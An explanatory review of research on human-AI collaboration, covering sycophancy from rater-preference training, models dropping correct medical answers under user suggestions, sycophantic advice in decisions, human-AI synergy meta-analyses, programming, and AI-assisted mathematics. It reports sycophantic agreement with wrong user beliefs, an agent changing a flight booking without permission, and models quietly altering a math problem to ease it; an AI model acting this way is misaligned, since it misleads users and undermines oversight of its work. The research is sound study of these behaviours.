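Training on raters' preferences can produce sycophancy even if nobody intends it. Suppose Dan wrongly believes he can deduct his new desk on his tax form and asks for help filling it in. One reply tells him he can't, and another cheerfully helps him do it. Raters who know the rule will prefer the correction, but the others may prefer the friendlier reply. If 30% know the rule and the rest choose the friendlier reply, that reply wins 70% of the comparisons, and the program that learns to predict raters' choices will score it higher. On a rule that most raters know, the correction would win. So a model trained this way could learn to correct people about familiar things and agree with them about obscure ones, where they most need correcting.

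*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites research showing that this kind of training can amplify sycophancy, and suggests changing the reward to account for unwarranted certainty.

### Holding an answer and holding "none of these"

People often suggest alternatives without insisting on them. A patient might ask whether stress could be causing a symptom, then whether an allergy could. In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such suggestions are enough to change a model's answer. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions from three medical collections, revealing the options gradually.

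The model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, it is then shown another wrong option and asked to keep its answer or switch. This repeats until the model switches or there are no wrong options left. The model passes only if it gives the right answer every time. Even a small chance of switching adds up, since a model with a 10% chance of switching at each suggestion would keep the right answer through three suggestions in only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of cases.

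In another version, the researchers remove the right answer, so the model should choose "none of the above" and keep choosing it. This version tests abstention and resembles a conversation in which a patient suggests one wrong diagnosis after another.

The table shows results for JAMA Clinical Challenges, a set of complicated real cases from medical journals.

| Model | Right with all options shown at once | Held the right answer | Held "none of the above" |
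|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% |

Revealing the options one by one lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 2.3 points, or about 9 of its 400 questions, but lowered GPT-4o's by 16.8 points and Llama's by 29.4. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen 2.5 72B is about as large as the Llama model and lost only 1.0 point.

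All three models in the table were much worse at holding an abstention. Guo and colleagues report drops of 29.5 points for GPT-5.2, 50.0 for GPT-4o and 41.5 for Llama. But these drops don't show how much the conversation itself reduced abstention, because the starting figures are the same as the models' scores for finding the right answer. Some models were already poor at choosing "none of the above" when they saw all the options together. The final rates are still worrying, since even GPT-5.2 endorsed a wrong diagnosis in about half of the cases.

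A model also needs to change its mind when a suggestion is right, so the researchers took cases in which a model had correctly rejected one wrong option. They then offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the right suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94.4% and 53.0%.

These rates show how much a model's agreement is worth. Suppose a quarter of a patient's suggestions are right. When GPT-5.2 agrees with one, the chance that it is right is

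(0.25 × 0.929) ÷ (0.25 × 0.929 + 0.75 × 0.201) = 61%

With GPT-4o, it is only 37%. A patient who keeps proposing diagnoses until the model's answer is yes may end up with little more than their own guess.

Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human approval is the cause, but they didn't compare models with and without it. Three Qwen 3 models accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often, close to half the time. A model that simply deferred to the user would accept nearly all of them, so these three may have been choosing almost at random rather than deferring, perhaps because they misinterpreted the format. The models in the study also had to answer without reasoning first, and the newest, GPT-5.2, is about a year old.

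### What agreeable advice does to decisions

Sycophantic advice can still be useful if it contains enough good information. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested its effect on 1,510 US adults, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating someone's tax bill or choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. People said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either decided straight away or first talked to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for up to four minutes. In half of the chats, the model had instructions meant to imitate an ordinary chat product. In the other half, it was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

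The ordinary version was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, but it still moved people away from that leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart on average, and the ordinary chats reduced this gap by about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, they also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the effect, 82% expected the chats to push people further apart.

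Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people tend to overlook reasons against what they already favour. If 38% of the model's points oppose their leaning, some will be new to them. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the points supported the person's leaning, and its chats no longer measurably narrowed the gap. It also seems to have reduced errors less than the ordinary version, while making people more certain of their choices.

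These decisions were small and mostly impersonal, and the suggested opening message described the problem fully. People may react differently when they care more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with a model. Those who used a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a non-sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The comparison shows that the kind of model matters, but it doesn't show whether people would have done better without a model.

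The two studies also differ on what users like. People discussing their conflicts trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to want to use it again. In the decision experiment, people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. That version was far more sycophantic than normal, so people may like some agreement but not that much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found that their ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average. They saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

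One added instruction changed the advice so much that the hidden instructions companies give their chat products probably matter a great deal. Removing compliments would do less, because flattery was the weakest predictor of the effect on people's choices. The share of supporting arguments predicted that effect better than agreement did.

Users can also avoid telling the model which answer they hope to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the models opening messages about the same decision but with opposite leanings, and the first replies favoured whichever leaning the message stated. A user choosing between two hotels, for example, could describe both without stating a preference and ask for the case against each. That should remove this bias, though the experiment didn't test whether it leads to better decisions.

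## Whether people and models together outperform either alone

The experiments so far gave mixed results on whether a model helps people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 results.

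To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g. Leaving out a small correction, it is

g = (average score together − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

On average, people working with an AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). There was therefore augmentation on average, but not synergy. The table shows how synergy varied.

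| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Results varied widely between experiments, and hardly any of that variation was random error, so the overall average is a poor guide to what any particular combination of person and model will achieve.

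### Why it matters who is better at the task

The largest difference in the table is between cases where the AI was the stronger partner and cases where people were. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%.

A review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who overrules the AI either corrects an error or introduces one. The drop from 73 to 69 right answers in 100 means that people introduced four more errors than they corrected.

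The people probably had little to contribute. Someone who could judge 10 reviews in 100 and tossed a coin for the other 90 would get 10 + 45 = 55 right. If their knowledge was unrelated to the AI's mistakes, they could judge only about 3 of the 27 reviews it got wrong. Even if they overruled the AI only when they knew better, the two together would reach 76%.

The same researchers used the same set-up for identifying birds, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time. This time people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures.

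Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Knowing which partner is better overall isn't enough to outperform both. If all Dan knows is that the AI gets 73% of reviews right and he gets 55%, his best policy is to follow it every time, which can only match its accuracy. To do better, he needs some sign that a particular answer is wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a general proof that rules for combining answers usually can't outperform the better partner if they use only each partner's overall accuracy.

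Researchers have worked hard to give people such signs, mainly by showing the AI's confidence or an explanation with each answer. Neither significantly affected synergy across the pooled experiments.

If the pattern holds for newer systems, synergy should become rarer as models improve, because the AI will be the stronger partner on more tasks. People could still gain a lot from working with AI, since people with the AI beat people alone by a larger margin than usual when the AI was the stronger partner (g = 0.74).

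It is uncertain whether this pattern holds for chat models, because most of these experiments took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In more than 95% of the systems studied, an algorithm gave its input and a person then made the final decision. A person using a chat model can also ask for reasons, supply a missing fact or try another approach. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people used chat assistants of several sizes to find facts in a collection of documents. They answered more accurately with every model than the assistant did alone, often by starting with a basic question and working towards the answer. The questions had clear right answers, so combining people and models doesn't always lead to a loss on this kind of task.

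People in experiments may also do badly because the task is new to them. A radiologist who uses a system for a year can learn where it fails, but a participant who sees 20 hotel reviews and is never told which were fake can't. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examine the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled to ask whether a lack of feedback and practice explains the negative average.

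### A model in place of a colleague

Employers often have a different comparison in mind. They want to know how a person with a model compares with two people.

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, using a chat and a shared workspace. The agent could write and edit text and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit an advertisement. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was human, though nearly everyone who worked with the agent guessed correctly.

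The teams made 11,024 advertisements, and people working with the agent submitted 50% more each than people in human pairs. But a human pair has two workers, so it still produced about a third more than one person with an agent (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). Both partners in a human pair also had to confirm every submission, which may have slowed them down.

A separate group of people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Advertisements from human-AI teams scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 lower for images, and raters were as likely to say they would click on them as on the others. The texts from human-AI teams were also more alike. Agents and image generators have improved since the experiment in October 2024, so the weakness with images may not have lasted.

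People treated the agent less like a colleague. They sent it 62% more messages than people sent human partners, and more of these were about the task. They made 62% fewer edits to the text themselves, and the agent did 58% of the text work, compared with 50% for a human partner. People who delegated more work to the agent got better text but not better images, and their advertisements were more like everyone else's. But people chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them may explain these results.

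Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Ju and Aral attribute this to better text and worse images cancelling out, but both effects were tiny. One extra point for text raised the click rate by 0.007 percentage points, so the human-AI teams' lead of 0.33 points would add about 0.002 percentage points to an average click rate of 0.15%, or roughly 1.5% more clicks. Their worse images would add about 4 cents to the price of a click, which was more than $11. With only about four clicks per advertisement, the test could easily have missed differences this small.

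The experiment didn't test people or the agent working alone, so its results can't show augmentation or synergy. Some people might have made just as many advertisements without a partner.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports an experiment in which 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. Half of each group could use a tool based on GPT-4, after an hour of training. Experts rated the quality of each proposal without knowing which group it came from.

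| Who worked on it | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Average length (words) | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 381 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 412 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 886 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 925 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Adding a second person when AI was already in use hardly changed the average quality of proposals, and the advantage of pairs with AI over pairs without it could be due to chance. So the AI and the colleague seem to have provided much the same help, at least for a typical proposal. Pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top tenth, but only their lead over people working alone without AI was statistically significant.

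Length makes the quality scores harder to interpret. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, and experts may give higher marks to a more detailed proposal even if the idea is no better. The experiment also had no proposals written by GPT-4 alone. Many people kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences, so GPT-4 might have scored nearly as well on its own.

The AI also helped people work outside their own specialism. Without it, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose market ideas, but with it the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Among employees who seldom developed products, pairs without AI did no better than individuals (+0.02), while individuals with AI did clearly better (+0.32). This helps people who have no specialist to ask. But if everyone's proposals move towards the same balance, the company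 may get less variety, as Ju and Aral found with advertisements.

Pairs without AI were better than people with AI at choosing between their ideas. Everyone came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. The pairs picked the idea that experts rated highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time.

Better ideas more than made up for worse choices. Suppose a pair's five ideas deserve 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the AI makes each one a point better. If people who miss the best idea pick one of the others at random, the average score of the chosen idea is

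without AI: 0.50 × 7 + 0.50 × 4.5 = 5.75

with AI: 0.37 × 8 + 0.63 × 5.5 = 6.43

If people with AI had chosen as well as the pairs without it, they would have averaged 6.75. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI may have praised people's ideas too readily, or that people understood the ideas less well because they hadn't fully worked them out themselves. Some may not have consulted the AI about the choice, in which case the problem would be how they judged ideas they had developed with it, not its advice.

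Pairs of students did better than students working with ChatGPT or Google in a smaller experiment by Min Tang and colleagues, with 202 students in Germany (Dolan, 2025, *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*). The students had to think of unusual uses for a fork and for a pair of trousers, and imagine the consequences of a world without food. Human judges found the pairs' ideas more original on all three tasks, and saw no meaningful difference between the ChatGPT and Google groups. On a fourth task, which called for a creative but useful solution to a problem, all three groups did equally well.

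An automated scoring system gave the opposite result, rating the ideas produced with ChatGPT as more creative. But it tended to score longer answers higher, and ChatGPT's lead disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

The two experiments with human pairs are less contradictory than they look. The students' task mostly required experience with forks, and a second student brings more of that but no specialist knowledge that ChatGPT lacks. At Procter & Gamble, experts rated the overall quality of a developed proposal, and knowledge of another department was useful. The employees had also had an hour's training. As in the advertisement experiment, none of the students worked alone, so ChatGPT may still have been better than no partner.

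### Skill at working with a model

Averages also hide differences between people. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used data from 667 people to separate skill at solving problems alone from skill at solving them with a model. They built on item response theory, a method for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of questions from a record of who got what right. *AUDITA* (2026), a test that compares people and AI on questions about sound recordings, gives a standard form of its equation:

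chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Riedl and Weidmann's model gives each person two abilities, θ (theta) for solving problems alone and κ (kappa) for solving them with an AI. It also estimates the AI's ability. Two numbers per person predicted the answers clearly better than one, which indicates that θ and κ are different abilities. How well a person solves problems alone is therefore an incomplete guide to how well they will do with an AI.

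The equation also helps explain who gains most. For a simplified example, suppose a is 1 and the model's help adds 1.5 points to Ruth's ability. On a question one point too hard for her, her chance of answering correctly rises by 35 percentage points, from 27% to 62%. On a question one point below her level, it rises by 19, from 73% to 92%. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the real results. People replaced a wrong answer of their own with a right one on 17% to 19% of the easiest questions and 31% to 38% of the hardest. Weaker problem solvers also gained more than stronger ones, though the stronger ones still did best overall.

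Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and working with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but the comparison is with people working alone, so by the stricter definition the gains show augmentation.

Whether the pairs also beat the models is harder to establish. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells a tool for measuring how well people work with AI, reports that GPT-4o scored 71% alone and Llama 39%, and that people with Llama reached 78%, which would beat both models. But the score a model gets alone can depend heavily on how it has to answer. In *ChatBench*, which tested the same two models, people using GPT-4o for high-school maths easily beat the score it got alone when it could reply only with a letter, but not the score it got when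 it could answer freely.

Riedl and Rosas define synergy differently, in terms of information. By their definition, a person and a model have synergy if together they supply information about the right answer that neither supplies alone. For example, if Ruth knows the first half of a door code and Dan knows the second, they can open the door only by combining what they know. A person and a model could meet this standard and still score lower than the model does by itself, because they might solve a few questions jointly but get many wrong that the model would have answered correctly alone.

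The evidence comes from questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. People still improved on these when they worked with it, so they can't simply have been copying its usual answer. But some of the improvement may have come from getting a second attempt, since some people had already tried the question alone.

Perspective-taking, or working out what someone else knows and adjusting to it, best distinguished people who were good at working with the AI. It predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. The same person also got better replies when they did more of it. The blog post's examples include telling the model that you are a beginner in physics and asking whether it could be wrong. At the other extreme, some people wrote "answer this question" without including the question.

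Many of these examples supply the information that people tend to leave out, which suggests why perspective-taking helps. But they don't show that training people in perspective-taking would improve their results, because someone who understands a question well may find it easier both to explain and to answer. Riedl and Rosas also report that people who did no perspective-taking got no benefit from the AI, but their estimate is too uncertain to support this. It ranges from a large loss to a gain almost as big as the one people made on questions the AI couldn't solve.

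### When people and models take turns

People and models can also combine their strengths without talking to each other. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess they saw a score, up to about 202, for how close the guess was in meaning to the hidden word. Every game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the best guess from each round went to the next player as a hint.

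Groups contained only people, only copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, or a mix of both. The researchers recorded the best score in each round and averaged these over the game. Mixed groups averaged 87.8, while Gemini-only groups averaged 65.3. Human groups and people who played all ten rounds alone scored in between.

Gemini nearly always guessed words close to the hint, even when the hint was poor. In the "compass" games, it kept guessing words related to musical instruments. People tried very different words when the score was low and stayed closer to the hint when the score was high. In mixed groups, Gemini received hints from people who had found better words, and its scores improved a lot, while the people's scores hardly changed.

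The mixed groups' main advantage was speed. They led in the early and middle rounds, but the human groups had caught up by the last two. The mixed groups therefore did better on average across all ten rounds, but had little advantage in the final guess.

Mixing two different models gave part of the same benefit. Groups of Gemini and GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8, better than groups of copies of either model but well below the groups that included people. Making Gemini's choices more random didn't help, and neither did letting its copies pass on written advice. But stronger models might search more widely. Players also never discussed a guess, so the experiment shows the value of different search habits rather than of conversation.

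### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure people and models together against different alternatives. The table shows the result of each comparison, with a dash where a study didn't make it.

| Study | Task | Against one person | Against people together | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Mostly choosing between options | Better | – | Worse |
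| Ju and Aral | Advertisements | – | More per worker, better text, worse images | – |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | New products | Better | About the same | – |
| Dolan | Unusual ideas | – | Less original | – |
| Riedl and Weidmann | Reasoning questions | Better | – | Depends on how the AI answers |
| Li and colleagues | Guessing a word | Better | Better early on, level at the end | Better |

Studies can reach different conclusions about the same task because they use different baselines. Suppose one person scores 50 on a funding application, two people score 60, a model scores 70, and one person with the model scores 65. One researcher could report that the model raises a person's score by 15 points, another that working with the model beats working with a colleague by 5, and a third that adding a person lowers the model's score by 5. The medical trial used another baseline, people with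 the internet, which is harder to beat than people with nothing.

The kind of task affects how a person and a model can combine their work. When a question has one right answer and the partners disagree, at most one of them can be right, so they gain only if they can tell which. A document, however, can include both a person's idea and the model's wording. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that results were better on creative tasks because these often need some human insight along with a lot of routine filling-in. But people may also have been the stronger partner on more of the creative tasks, because AI was still limited at writing and drawing when many of those experiments took place.

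This suggests giving each partner the parts it does better, instead of having both do everything and then choosing between their answers. Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the work this way in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the uncertainty ranges from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss. Ju and Aral let people in the advertising experiment divide the work as they liked, though a natural division would have been for the agent to write the text and the person to choose the picture.

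## What people contribute to expert work as models grow stronger

To divide work well, people need to know which parts they still do better than a model, and in expert work those parts are changing quickly. Suppose a hospital asks a programmer for software that schedules its nurses. Someone has to choose the problem, since the hospital may need more nurses instead of better schedules. Someone also has to supply context, such as the rule that nobody works an early shift straight after a late one, propose a method, check the schedules it produces, and take responsibility if a ward has no nurse on Sunday night. A model may take over one of these jobs and leave the rest to the programmer, so a single score for the two together may not show what the programmer added.

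### Context and ideas in programming

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CentaurEval*, tried to isolate what the programmer contributes by writing tasks that neither a person nor a model could easily finish alone. They wrapped ordinary programming problems in vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, which models handled badly, and added tedious coding that would take a person too long. They kept a type of task only if their main model solved at most 5% of the trial versions and other leading models at most 10%.

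Forty-five students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents each did two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4. They had an hour for each task. The same model also attempted 450 versions of the tasks alone. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Difficulty | Model alone | Person alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
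| Easy | 1.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Hard | 0.0 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| All | 0.67 | 18.89 | 31.11 |

The result shows synergy as well as augmentation. Participants passed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with the model, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers chose tasks that models fail, so the result doesn't show how common synergy is in ordinary programming. The result does fit the pooled experiments, where combinations did best when the person was the stronger partner.

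The model also contributed ideas. In a questionnaire, 23 of the 45 participants (51%) reported that it had suggested a fundamentally different approach, such as another algorithm or software library. Luo and colleagues write that these participants adopted the suggested approach, but the question covered only what the AI had done. The 23 included 12 of the 15 best performers but only 11 of the other 30. Strong programmers may be better at recognising a good suggestion, so this doesn't show that asking a model for strategies would help everyone.

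One participant had to write a program for a puzzle in which matching pairs disappear from a grid and the remaining pieces fall into the gaps. The instructions didn't explain what happens when a column empties. They said only that the game should behave like an old prototype, which was far too slow. At first the participant left everything to the agent, which copied the prototype's exhaustive search and ran out of time.

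The participant then told the agent to ignore that method, remove any pair it found, and look again. This was the right direction, but the program still rescanned the whole board after every move. The agent proposed keeping a list of the rows and columns that had just changed and checking only those. It wrote about 200 lines of code, the participant found most of the remaining bugs, and the agent fixed them. Both had supplied part of the method, but only the participant had realised the old code was misleading.

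Other pairs failed because neither the person nor the agent realised this, and both adopted the prototype's method. Some people had sound ideas but let the agent pursue a wrong approach for more than 40 of their 60 minutes before looking at it.

Closer involvement isn't always better, though. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five levels of human participation, from full automation, through equal partnership, to work that a human leads and an agent helps with when asked. Programs play the humans. In one task, a traveller wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day, but the opening request doesn't mention the cabin. Under full automation, the agent kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got approval first. When the human led, the result was also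 right but took 50% more turns.

Across six kinds of work, including customer service, coding and bargaining, having the human and the agent work as equal partners completed up to 65.4% of the tasks that had failed under full automation, and raised scores by up to 36.7 points. These are the best results, and giving the human more authority than that sometimes made results worse. The humans were also simulated, and real people may help less, since simulated users tend to be unusually cooperative. Still, the traveller supplied a preference and a permission, and a more capable agent would need both just as much.

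### Whether the help saves time

An expert may also want a model to save time on work they could do without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI saved experienced open-source developers time by randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use it for. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up. One possible reason is that they knew their projects well, so explaining the context to a model and checking its work could take longer than writing the code themselves.

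METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and 4% less time for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Either result could be due to chance, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

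This can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 hours with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away developers who would otherwise have accepted working without AI.

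A participant in the first trial had also held back important tasks, according to the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The participant also predicted that citing the result in another three months would be a mistake. That seems about right, since the second trial started soon afterwards and the slowdown didn't reappear.

Asking people how much time AI saves them avoids having to find volunteers to work without it, but their answers may be far too high. In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. But METR's staff gave the lowest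 estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been before. The trials no longer support the claim that AI slows experienced programmers down, but nobody has a good measurement of how much it speeds them up.

### What a doctor can add to a model's diagnosis

Much of what doctors contribute is context. They examine the patient, notice what the patient hasn't mentioned and order tests. An experiment with written cases leaves this work out, because whoever wrote the case has already gathered the findings. Such an experiment mainly tests how well doctors propose a diagnosis and judge the one the model proposes.

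In expert work, the model often performs better than the person using it. Neither of the two trials of doctors mentioned earlier showed that doctors with AI reliably did better than the AI alone.

One possible remedy is for the doctor and the model each to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the other's. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 patients. Of the other 20, the model is right on 13, the doctor on 5, and neither on 2. The doctor would get 5 of these right by always keeping their own diagnosis and 13 by always accepting the model's. If a scan or a specialist can settle each disagreement, they get 18. A doctor who sees the model's answer first may go along with it, and some of the 5 patients the doctor would have diagnosed correctly would then never get the scan.

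The benefit comes from the further test, so this arrangement helps less when there isn't one. It also doesn't help patients when the doctor and the model agree but are both wrong.

### Who has the ideas in mathematics

In mathematics, models have gone within about a year from occasionally helping with ideas to producing whole proofs. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in September 2025 described correcting GPT-5 over several rounds, much as he might a graduate student. Aaronson thought the model could help experts who were stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper.

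By May 2026, a model could produce most of a proof but still need a mathematician at a crucial point. Marc Lackenby was using AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a square. Mathematicians often describe a group with a list of rules. The group of quarter turns needs only one rule, that four turns bring the square back to where it started. Without that rule, the turns would never repeat and the group would be infinite. The problem is whether every finite group has a description like this, in which deleting any one rule makes the group infinite.

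Lackenby's account in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (2026) gives the order of events:

1. Lackenby gave the system the problem.
2. The system proposed a proof, then found a flaw in it. There was one case it didn't know how to handle.
3. Lackenby worked through the argument and found a way to handle that case.
4. The system confirmed that the fix was correct and wrote up the proof.
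5. Lackenby edited it, defined two related kinds of description and adapted the proof to cover them.
6. The system checked and corrected the paper, and Lackenby submitted it.

A referee then noticed that the proof could be taken a little further, and Lackenby added another theorem and a consequence.

The system supplied essentially the whole argument, but it would have had no proof without the third step. It also reported the flaw, so Lackenby knew where to look. The model would have failed a test that scored it alone, but scoring only the finished paper wouldn't have shown how little was left to fix. One successful case can't show how often a mathematician's guidance rescues a proof and how often it fails.

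The same system also helps lay out options for which problem to work on, though the user still chooses. In a sample session in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the user wants to prove limits for variants of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. Before starting, the system identifies the two variants that are still open. It then asks whether the user wants to work on one or both, and whether to look for the exact limit or any limit they can prove.

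Three months later, *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) reported that mathematicians had solved further problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models suggested strategies, found relevant results and designed computer searches, and the mathematicians independently checked every argument and computation. Some ways of using the models were much more productive than others, so the mathematicians' skill with them still mattered.

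In November, the model supplied the main ideas for a result that experts had failed to find for decades. Suppose an engineer wants to link 1,000 towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. Any method has to read the whole list of costs, so the fastest possible method does a roughly fixed amount of work per link. Researchers had achieved this with methods that make some choices at random. The best method without randomness was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below about 5 for any list that could exist in practice.

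Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They contributed by carefully verifying the work, then simplifying and clarifying it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

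The contrast with Lackenby's paper suggests that experts' share of the ideas shrank considerably in six months. But the problems and systems were different, and both accounts come from people whose attempts succeeded. People also had little to do at the start of the spanning tree work, because the problem was already famous and can be fully stated in a few sentences.

Some mathematicians also use models to check results. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), a paper on a related problem, discloses that its authors used Claude Fable 5.2 and ChatGPT for checking and reviewing the results, and for drafting and editing.

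### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Software now checks some proofs that are too long for any person to check. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to finish it.

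Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that it is the statement they care about. In October, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are to solve. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker result than the accompanying paper. The difference doesn't affect the refutation, but anyone using the exact figure would need to know about it.

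Models can also change the question. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs, reports that models sometimes altered a problem to make it easier. The system therefore compares each statement with the original word by word. Software can do part of this checking too, as long as a person has stated the problem correctly.

Understanding a proof takes longer than verifying it. The day after OpenAI published 372 mathematical results in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by anyone yet. One proof settled the unique games conjecture, and even Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found much of the proof unclear. After the exponential-time result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs that gave up some precision to be easier to follow. OpenAI also arranged for three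 leading theorists to verify and study its proof.

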